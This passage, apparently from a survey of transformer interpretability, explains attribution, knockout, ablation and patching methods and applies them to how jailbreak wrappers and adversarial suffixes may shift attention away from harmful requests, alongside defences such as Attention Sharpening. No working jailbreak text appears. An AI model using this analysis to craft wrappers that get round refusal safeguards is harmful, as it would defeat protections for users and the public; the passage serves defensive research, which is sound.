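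| Score | Restaurant and business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × full gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The sign and the size each helped, and together they removed most of the errors, though the method did worse in transformers.

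The method of Chefer and colleagues discards negative values, which limits what it can show. If an analyst uses it to explain a refusal, a wrapper that pushed strongly against refusing may score zero, like a token with no influence. Running the method again with compliance as the chosen output might reveal the wrapper, but the two heatmaps may not be on the same scale. The method's gradients also describe only the effects of tiny changes. When a request contains two alarming words and either would be enough for a refusal, a small change to one may have almost no effect, even though the model relied on both.

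### Relevance propagation and the MLPs

Rollout, flow and contribution norms leave out the MLPs, which can change what a head has copied. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) switched individual MLP neurons on or off and changed a model's next word after "Ice bears live in the" from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store". An attention heatmap might correctly show that the model attended to "Ice bears" and still leave out the MLP step that produced the answer.

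Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the chosen output. It divides that score among the parts of the network that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input tokens. If two inputs contributed 7 and 3 to a neuron's value of 10, they receive 70% and 30% of its relevance. The total should stay constant from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so that the input tokens' scores add up to the original output score. Relevance can also be negative, which indicates evidence against the output.

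Attention requires extra rules, because a head multiplies weights by values and computes the weights with a softmax. Achtibat and colleagues split the relevance equally between the weights and the values. For the softmax they use

Rᵢ(score) = xᵢ (Rᵢ(weight) − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ(weight))

where xᵢ is token i's score before the softmax and sᵢ is its attention weight. Return to the prompt without the wrapper, treat the span and the rest as one token each, and suppose that the weight on the span arrives with a relevance of 1 and the other weight with none. The scores are ln 6 and ln 4, about 1.79 and 1.39, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The rule gives the span's score a relevance of 1.79 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.72 and the other score 1.39 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.55. The other token has negative relevance because a higher score for it would take weight away from the span.

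This makes the method attractive for studying wrappers, which can influence the output by taking attention weight from other tokens as well as through what a head copies from them. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) had identified attention heads and normalisation layers as the main causes of unreliable gradient explanations, and its remedy was to pass no relevance through the softmax. That avoids the problem but treats the attention weights as fixed, so a wrapper would get no relevance for the weight it takes from other tokens.

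The softmax rule also has drawbacks. In the example, the two relevances sum to only 0.16, and the remaining 0.84 goes to a term that belongs to no token. Achtibat and colleagues count that term as preserved, but it doesn't appear in a heatmap of the input. The division also depends on the absolute size of the scores. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the rule would now give 1.12 and −0.95. Two models that compute the same thing could therefore get different heatmaps.

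Conservation doesn't guarantee sensible scores either. Chefer and colleagues point out that relevances can become huge when a large positive number and a large negative one add up to a small result. For example, 101 and −100 add up to 1, so they get relevances of 101 and −100, and the total is still correct. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers passed no relevance through the MLPs. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues found that existing versions also ignored the information about each token's position, which breaks conservation.

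### Testing an attribution by deletion

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP explained Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and other models more faithfully than the alternatives. Researchers usually support such claims with deletion tests. If an attribution is right, removing the highest-scoring tokens should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should preserve the output (sufficiency).

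Deleting a token also creates a text unlike those the model learned from, and the output may change because the text is strange. The result depends on the deletion method too. Liu and colleagues averaged over three methods: cutting the token out, setting the attention to it to zero, and replacing it with a placeholder. Each does a different kind of damage, so averaging makes the result depend less on any one method but doesn't remove the problem.

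Some researchers soften the test by keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods that give high scores to many tokens, because keeping more of the text changes the output less. They corrected for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token was the same for every method. They repeated the test for averages from 5 to 95% and measured the area under the resulting curve. The table gives sufficiency results for film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns use different scales, so only the order within each is comparable.

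| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Original sufficiency | Sufficiency with equal retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Size of the gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Zeroing each token in turn | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

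In the original test, random scores ranked above every established method in the table. With equal retention, random scores ranked last, and raw attention moved from near the bottom to the top. So a ranking of attribution methods can depend more on how the test treats the scores than on the attributions themselves.

The corrected results, which cover five datasets, don't favour any one method, and none was clearly best on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, random numbers averaged 0.779 in Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above raw attention at 0.768. Most methods beat random numbers only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. In Llama 3.1 70B, raw attention had the best average for sufficiency and the second best for comprehensiveness, while three gradient methods did worse than random numbers on comprehensiveness. A more elaborate attribution therefore isn't necessarily more faithful.

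Deleting text also changes the attention weights. In the opening example, cutting the wrapper would raise the span's weight from 0.3 back to 0.6, so any change in the output could come from losing the wrapper's content or from the model attending more to the span. Huang and Chan therefore ran a second version of their test in which they kept the attention weights from the original text. In that version, several methods did consistently better than raw attention, though often by small margins. They conclude that what the model copies from some high-weight words has little effect on the output. For a jailbreak, recomputing the attention measures the wrapper's whole effect, while fixing it isolates the effect of the wrapper's content.

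All these tests explain the choice of the next token, but a model may write many sentences before it reaches the part an analyst wants to explain. It could restate a harmful request in its own words and then attend mostly to the restatement. An attribution that counts only direct influence from the prompt would miss the request's influence through the restatement.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such indirect influence. They score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether the user or the model wrote it. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1 for each generated sentence. The total influence Y then follows from the matrix of direct influences A:

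Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

Suppose a model's restatement depends 0.7 on the request and 0.3 on the wrapper, and its answer depends 0.8 on the restatement and 0.1 each on the request and the wrapper. If we count only direct influence, the request and the wrapper look equally important. Adding their indirect influence through the restatement gives the request 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 and the wrapper 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34.

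In deletion tests with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences one by one with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence. Their graphs beat the direct attributions in all 40 comparisons on two datasets of retrieval and question answering, by 11% on average, and in all 40 on maths problems, by 16%. These comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same examples with different models, attribution methods and measures, and some of the gaps were tiny. But the graphs also did better in 17 of 20 comparisons that, instead of deleting sentences, checked whether the attribution covered those needed to solve a maths problem. Like rollout, the method assumes that influence multiplies along a path and is never negative, so it can't represent a sentence that makes a model less likely to comply.

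### Harmful posts that a classifier missed

These methods have a practical use in content moderation. When a classifier misses a hateful or toxic post, a heatmap seems to show why. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network, and had three people label each as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label, on average 5 or 6 per post. Mathew and colleagues turned the highlights into target attention weights and trained some classifiers to match them.

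In one example, they write that BERT "attends to" several of the words that people had highlighted in a hateful post, yet it labelled the post merely offensive. BERT's highlights came from LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, so the example isn't direct evidence about attention weights. It does show that a classifier can depend on the right words and still assign the wrong label.

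Mathew and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their explanations by measuring how much the classifier's confidence changed when they removed the words an explanation had picked out, and when they kept only those words. Classifiers that labelled posts accurately did not score well on faithfulness, or on agreement with the human highlights. Training on the highlights reduced bias against the groups that the posts mentioned. It also pushes attention towards words that people find convincing, so the resulting attention heatmap may look right even if it is unfaithful.

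Some apparent misses may be errors in the labels. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier, also trained on human highlights, that disagreed with 597 of 1,922 HateXplain labels. Two reviewers judged 335 of those labels problematic. They looked only at disagreements, so the figure doesn't give an error rate for the dataset. Still, an analyst should check the label before explaining a classifier's apparent mistake.

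Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied missed posts more directly. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 20,000 reader comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on another 4,000. Its accuracy was 94%, but a classifier that called every comment harmless would have reached 92%. RoBERTa missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments.

Dhara and Sheth explained selected predictions from a toxicity classifier with two methods, neither of which uses attention weights. Shapley values average how much the output changes when a word joins different subsets of the other words. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text. For toxic comments that the classifier caught, the Shapley values were concentrated on explicit insults. For harmless comments that it flagged, they sometimes picked out a single provocative word. For toxic comments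 that it missed, integrated gradients gave weak scores spread over many words, which Dhara and Sheth interpret as a failure to capture subtle or implicit toxicity.

The weak attribution scores add little support for that interpretation, though it may still be right. Both methods give attributions that sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for a baseline. A missed comment has a low toxicity score by definition. If the baseline is a blank input that also scores low, the attributions for toxicity must sum to nearly zero, whatever the reason for the miss.

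Dhara and Sheth examined representative cases rather than testing their explanations by deletion, and they list the lack of a quantitative test of faithfulness among the study's limitations. When the classifier misses a toxic comment, a useful test would be to delete the text around the insult. If the classifier then flagged the insult, the surrounding text had probably been lowering the toxicity score. If it still didn't flag the insult, it probably couldn't detect it even on its own, and giving those words more attention would be unlikely to help.

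## How attention is tested by removing or replacing it

To test the role of attention, researchers can keep the text fixed and change the model's internal values while it runs. They can stop one position from attending to another, alter a head's attention weights, replace the head's output, or copy in values from a run on a different text. Deleting words from the prompt can't isolate attention's effect, because it changes everything the model computes from those words.

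### Blocking one position from reading another

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, where they studied how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The model predicts the next word at the last position, so information about Beats Music must reach that position through attention. To block the direct route, they set the attention scores from the last position to the subject's tokens to minus infinity in every head of a chosen range of layers. The softmax then gives those tokens a weight of exactly 0, and the rest of the model runs as usual.

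Researchers tested GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the original answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut that probability by 35 to 45%, mostly in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation (such as "is owned by") first and the subject later.

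A large drop shows that the answer depended on direct reading in those layers. A small drop is harder to interpret because a later position, such as one in a wrapper, may already hold a copy of the information that the last position can still read.

Knockout also increases the head's attention to the remaining text. In the earlier wrapper example, a head gave 0.3 of its attention to the harmful span, 0.5 to the wrapper and 0.2 to everything else. With the span blocked, the wrapper's weight rises to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If the model then complies, it may be because the head no longer attends to the request or because it attends more to the wrapper. Blocking unrelated text with a similar total weight is a useful control, because it also shifts weight onto the wrapper.

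*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) uses the word "knockout" for a different intervention, which blocks the whole output of an attention or MLP module. In Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs to recalling a fact at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues had found that early MLPs were the main source in older GPT models, so a result about one model family may not hold for another.

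### Changing the pattern or removing the head

Researchers can also shift attention scores without blocking anything, as Dangal and Shakya did for articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. In the example, the exponentiated scores sum to 6 for the span, 10 for the wrapper and 4 for the rest. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to each of the span's scores doubles its sum to 12. The span's weight then rises from 0.30 to 0.46, and the wrapper's falls from 0.50 to 0.38. Researchers can repeat this with several positive and negative constants to check whether refusals rise and fall with the weight on the request.

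*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a more drastic change by replacing the chosen heads' attention weights with equal weights for every position they can attend to. The content of the text then no longer affects where the heads attend, but each head still outputs the average of what it would copy from each position. The paper calls this "mean-ablate", although mean ablation usually refers to a different intervention.

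Ablating an attention head normally replaces its entire output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares three replacements. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on a different text. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the head's output by a chosen factor, where 0 removes the output and a factor above 1 amplifies it.

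Removing a head and changing its attention pattern can have very different effects. Suppose a head adds 4 points to the refusal score per unit of weight on the request and subtracts 1 point per unit of weight on the rest of the prompt. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it adds 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 points. Removing the head by zero ablation therefore lowers the score by 0.5 points. If a researcher instead blocks the head from attending to the request, all its weight goes to the rest of the prompt and it contributes −1 point, which lowers the score by 1.5 points, three times as much as removing the head.

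Ablating an attention head measures what its output contributes compared with whatever replaces it, while changing only its attention pattern measures how much the model's behavior depends on which tokens the head attends to. If ablating a head makes the model refuse less often, the head's output affects refusal, but its attention to the harmful request may not matter.

### Copying values from another run

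Activation patching uses two prompts and three runs. In an example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. In the third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one component's output with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component's output was enough to change the answer.

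Researchers often express the result as the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores. In the notation of Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, slightly simplified, this is

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

where g is the behaviour's score in each run, "clean" is the run that supplies the saved value, and "corrupted" is the run that receives it. Suppose the model's preference for refusing is 4 on a bare request and −2 on the same request inside a role-play scene. If copying one head's output from the bare run raises the second number to 1, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5.

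Patching in the opposite direction copies a value from the role-play run into the bare run. If the refusal disappears, it depended on the value that the patch overwrote. The two directions can give different results, as the last example in this section shows.

Patching is harder with jailbreaks because the wrapper changes the prompt's length, so most token positions in the two runs don't match. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) patch at the formatting tokens just before the reply, which are the same in every prompt. They use knockout on successful jailbreaks to test whether one route through attention is necessary for the jailbreak to work, and patching on failed ones to test whether it is sufficient.

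### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests on their own, but only 10 of them inside a role-play scene. A researcher suspects that one attention head moves information about the request's harmfulness to the last token position. The results below are invented.

| Property | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Replace the head's output on the bare requests with its average | Refusals fall from 90 to 20 |
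| Sufficiency | Copy the head's output from each bare request into the role-play version | Refusals rise from 10 to 75 |
| Specificity to the head | Make an equally large change to another head's output on the bare requests | Refusals fall from 90 to 88 |
| Specificity to refusal | Replace the suspected head's output on 100 harmless questions | Correct answers fall from 95 to 94 |

A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying it restores the behaviour where it was missing. An effect is specific if changing other parts doesn't produce it and the change that does leaves other behaviours intact. All three are matters of degree and apply only to the kinds of prompts tested. Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the model, since later layers have to turn the head's harm signal into a refusal.

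These results would be good evidence about the head, but they wouldn't show that its attention to the request matters. The head might get the warning from a formatting token that had already gathered it from the request. To test the attention pattern, the researcher would have to block only the head's attention to the request and see whether refusals still fell.

### Unnatural states, baselines and metrics

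An intervention can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that the model may then behave erratically. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend from the last position to the correct name and copy it.

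Zhang and Nanda either replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or added random noise to its vector. On the original sentences, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After the swap, they attended to the other name in the same way, but after the noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the original behaviour after the swap, but only about half of it after the noise. The noise seems to have removed information and also disrupted the mechanism, so Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps.

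The choice of baseline and of which words to alter also affects which parts look important. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLPs on factual prompts had a peak effect two to five times higher when the prompts were corrupted with noise than when words were swapped. Tests that altered the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while tests that altered the first two names found all three with almost every method. A study of refusal that compares harmful requests with harmless ones may therefore find different heads from one that compares bare requests with wrapped ones.

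Even "zero" is a less neutral baseline than it sounds. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 2 removes the difference, and setting it to 1 makes it look as it does for the false statement. Setting it to 0 pushes it past that point. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such replacements on one scale:

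λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the two natural values, and Δ is the second natural value minus the first. In the example, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so leaving the neuron at 3 gives λ = 1. Replacement values of 2, 1 and 0 give λ = 0, −1 and −2. Zero ablation therefore gives a different λ for each pair of prompts, and the researcher usually doesn't know its value.

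The choice of metric can also hide effects. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the probability of the original answer averaged only 0.03. A head that works against that answer could hardly lower it further, so measuring probability missed one of two such heads. Measuring the difference between the model's scores for the two names detected both, because that difference can keep falling. The same problem would arise with a successful jailbreak if a researcher measured the probability of refusal, which is already close to zero.

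Changing several layers at once can also exaggerate an effect. When Zhang and Nanda restored a window of neighbouring MLPs at once, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects. Geva and colleagues blocked attention over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, so they measured the joint effect of each window.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can make up for a part that researchers remove. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the leading answer, with the total effect, which is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, the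 total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect, though it should have been at least as large if later layers simply relied on the ablated one.

Researchers found two reasons why a model can recover part of the score it loses when an attention layer is ablated. A later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where this self-repair was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

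Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head contributed.

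How much the rest of the model compensated for a removed head varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Some of it was a side effect of normalisation. Before scoring the next word, a model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

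In more recent work, Ahmad and colleagues question whether the rest is really a repair. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. They weakened or reversed the signal in the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, and tracked 81 later units. In 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the change in the signal. Of those, 52 were what they call counterweights, which shifted towards supporting the verdict as the main signal weakened. Many had opposed the verdict in the untouched model, so the apparent repair was their existing opposition weakening. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. The study covers one task and one position in the text, and the researchers selected units linked to words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

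*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M, a much smaller model. As the experiment removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one by one, the heads that suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect, while the net contribution of backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response, and it made the suppressing heads more helpful to the answer. How a model compensates can therefore depend on whether a researcher removes a head completely or blocks one of its paths.

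Whichever account is right, ablation can understate a head's effect in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda think this is a smaller problem for deciding whether a head matters at all, because the repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Patching can also make the opposite error and change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this for patches that copy only one direction of a component's vector and leave the rest alone. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

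y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network returns its input. The first hidden value has no influence on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the network runs on 1, with values patched in from a run on 5 along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally. The first hidden value differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits that difference evenly between the first two values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect on the output as changing the input to 5, but it leaves the third value, which normally carries the signal, unchanged.

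Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, on the task with the two names. Copying the layer's full vector from a sentence with the names in the other order slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Copying only a single direction, chosen to have the largest effect, reduced that preference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

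In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the check to the third hidden value in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier. With the disconnected part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject this direction too. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that when several components contribute to an answer, one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

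The reply shows that failing this check doesn't prove a direction is misleading. Makelov and colleagues also accept that, in the small network, which direction counts as the true carrier depends on how one describes the hidden layer. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, since copying the whole MLP vector had almost none of the intended effect. Because of this warning, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches only the residual stream and chooses parts of the vector that vary almost independently.

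Joshi and colleagues urge caution about refusal, and dormant pathways give a concrete reason for it. A direction that can make a model refuse may not be one that ordinarily determines whether it refuses.

### Two heads that back each other up

Suppose heads A and B both attend to a harmful request and write the same warning signal at the last position. A later MLP triggers a full refusal if at least one of the heads writes that signal.

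| Heads that write the warning | Response to the bare request |
|---|---|
| A and B | Refuses |
| B only, after removing A | Refuses |
| A only, after removing B | Refuses |
| Neither, after removing both | Complies |

When either of two heads, A or B, can trigger a refusal by writing a warning, ablating one head at a time has no effect, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Patching gives the opposite impression. If a role-play scene stops both heads from writing the warning, copying in either head's output from a run without the scene restores the refusal.

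The same arrangement can make a heatmap misleading. A heatmap of head A would show that it attends less to the request inside the scene, and restoring its attention would restore the refusal. But this doesn't show that A's loss of attention was enough to cause the failure. The model would still have refused if the scene had affected only A, because the failure required both heads to attend less to the request.

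Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a real case of this kind in GPT-2 Small. The model's preference for the right name was 2.57, and removing all three name movers lowered it only to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, which made up most of the difference. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

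Their method for finding backups removes a known set of heads, here the three name movers, and then ranks every other head by how much more its own removal now matters. They scored the ranking by the probability that it placed a real backup above another head, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they started by removing other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

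The method must start from a known set of heads, and in the two-head case, ablating heads one at a time would not reveal that set. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so testing every pair would take 523,776 ablations per prompt. Copying each head's output, one at a time, from the refused run into the role-play run would take only 1,024 patches and would find both A and B.

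## Did the model attend too little to the harmful request?

Hu and colleagues provide the best support for this diagnosis. They measured a loss of attention in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under several kinds of attack, and built a defence based on it. Their measurements leave little doubt that the attention pattern changes, but it is much harder to establish whether the change makes the models comply.

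### The case for lost attention

Hu and colleagues measure each head's weight on the request, read from the last position of the prompt, with and without a wrapper. They call the ratio the attention rate:

attention rate = weight on the request inside the wrapper / weight on the request alone

A rate of 1 means that the request kept all its weight, and a rate of 0.5 means that it lost half.

The main experiment used 100 harmful requests, each followed by 60 tokens that an automated search kept changing until the model was more likely to comply. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate over all layers and heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell in Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

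Hu and colleagues then tested two other kinds of attack, one that rewrites the text around the request and one that puts example dialogues before it. These attacks don't readily produce a series of versions that goes from failure to success, so they took finished wrappers and replaced between an eighth and all of the tokens with the letter "x". The more of the original wrapper they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate was.

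Two existing defences show the same pattern, although neither targets attention. Token Highlighter shrinks the vectors of the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. When Hu and colleagues made either defence stronger, attacks succeeded less often and the attention rate rose.

In all these comparisons, the attack was more successful when attention to the request was lower, as we would expect if lost attention caused compliance.

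### What a fixed length rules out

Even harmless added text lowers the attention rate, because its tokens compete with the request's tokens in the softmax. In the main experiment, the added text was 60 tokens long at both the start and the end of the search, so its length can't explain why the rate fell from 0.8 to 0.3, though it can help explain why the rate began at 0.8 instead of 1.

A fixed length doesn't rule out competition from the content of those 60 tokens. Let R be the sum of the exponentiated attention scores on the request, O the sum on everything else in the bare prompt, and W the sum on the wrapper. If the wrapper leaves R and O unchanged, the attention rate for one head is

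rate = (R + O) / (R + O + W)

A rate of 0.8 then means that W is 0.25 times R + O, and a rate of 0.3 means that it is 2.33 times R + O. The search could have produced the whole fall by finding tokens that make W about nine times as large, without changing any score on the request. "The model attended less to the request" and "the model attended more to the wrapper" would then describe the same change. We can't tell from the attention rate which of them matters for compliance.

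The median also counts every head equally. A head whose weight on the request falls from 0.001 to 0.0003 has the same attention rate as one whose weight falls from 0.5 to 0.15, though the second is far more likely to affect the answer. If only a few heads carry information about the request to the end of the prompt, the median over hundreds of heads may not reflect changes in their attention.

The attention rate would be more useful if it were lower for requests the model answered than for requests wrapped in the same way that it refused. The main experiment doesn't test this, because it compares the start of the search with its end. Hu and colleagues later ran the same attack on undefended models to get a baseline for their defence, and the attack succeeded on only 11% of requests in Llama. They also list Gemma among the models that resisted it well. Since the rate fell in both models, it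 seems to have fallen for many requests that the models continued to refuse.

The masking experiment and the two defences have a different weakness: they change the text or its vectors. Replacing half of a role-play scene with the letter "x" makes the scene less distracting but also less persuasive. Either effect could bring back the refusal, and the attention rate would rise whichever effect was responsible.

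### A defence that could work in two ways

Hu and colleagues also propose a defence, Attention Sharpening, that doesn't change the text. It divides the attention scores by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax, so the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt get a larger share of the weight, while the total weight on the prompt stays the same.

They tested it on jailbreak prompts for 100 harmful requests, using only prompts that had already succeeded. To measure any loss of quality in ordinary answers, they had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older model. The table gives averages over the four models.

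| Defence | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Ordinary answers that GPT-4 preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83% |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 81% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 83% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66% |

Attention Sharpening roughly halved the jailbreak success rate with a small loss in quality, and it needs no extra computation. The share of jailbreaks that still succeeded ranged from 28% in Gemma to 75% in Mistral. The success rate without the defence is 100% because Hu and colleagues selected prompts that had worked. The models' outputs are partly random, so some of these prompts might have failed on a second try without any defence.

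A second test avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues ran the automated search against models that already had the defence. The average success rate was 42% without the defence, 34% with it at T = 0.4, and 23% at T = 0.2. The more vulnerable models accounted for most of the benefit. The rate fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama.

The defence seems to work, at least in some models, but the reason is uncertain because sharpening favours the tokens that already have the highest scores. Suppose the request has an attention weight of 0.3, the wrapper 0.5 and the rest of the prompt 0.2, and treat each as one token. A temperature of 0.5 squares these weights and rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.24, 0.66 and 0.11, so the request loses even more weight. Sharpening can raise the request's weight only in heads where some of its tokens still outscore most of the others.

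Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two explanations for the defence. If attention concentrates on the request, the model may recognise it as harmful and refuse. If attention concentrates on the wrapper, the model may lose track of the request and write something off topic and therefore harmless. In the second case, the defence would work by worsening the supposed cause of the jailbreak. Their comparison of defences covers success rates, answer quality and the computation required, but not the attention rate under sharpening, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

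*DETAM* (2025) describes a defence that fits the hypothesis better. The defence locates the user's core request, then multiplies the attention weight on those tokens in selected heads. The request therefore always gains weight in those heads, whatever the wrapper's scores are.

### Wrapped requests that the model still refused

A more direct test is to compare wrapped requests that a model answered with ones it refused. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They began with a hypothesis much like Hu and colleagues', that wrappers draw attention away from the request and thereby make models comply.

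Gautam and colleagues put 200 harmful requests into four kinds of jailbreak wrapper and two kinds of harmless one. For each model, they kept only the requests that it refused without a wrapper, which left 198 for Qwen2.5 7B, 130 for Llama 3.1 8B and 32 for Mistral 7B. The jailbreak wrappers drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. The researchers also measured how evenly the heads spread their attention, and how much of it went to the first token and to nearby tokens. None of these measures reliably separated the two outcomes.

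This result weakens the claim that lost attention predicts compliance, but it isn't a direct test of the attention rate. Gautam and colleagues measured how much the request's own tokens attended to the wrapper, while Hu and colleagues measured how much the last position attended to the request. A wrapper could affect the first measure the same way in every run but affect the second differently when the model complies. Averages could also hide a difference in a few heads.

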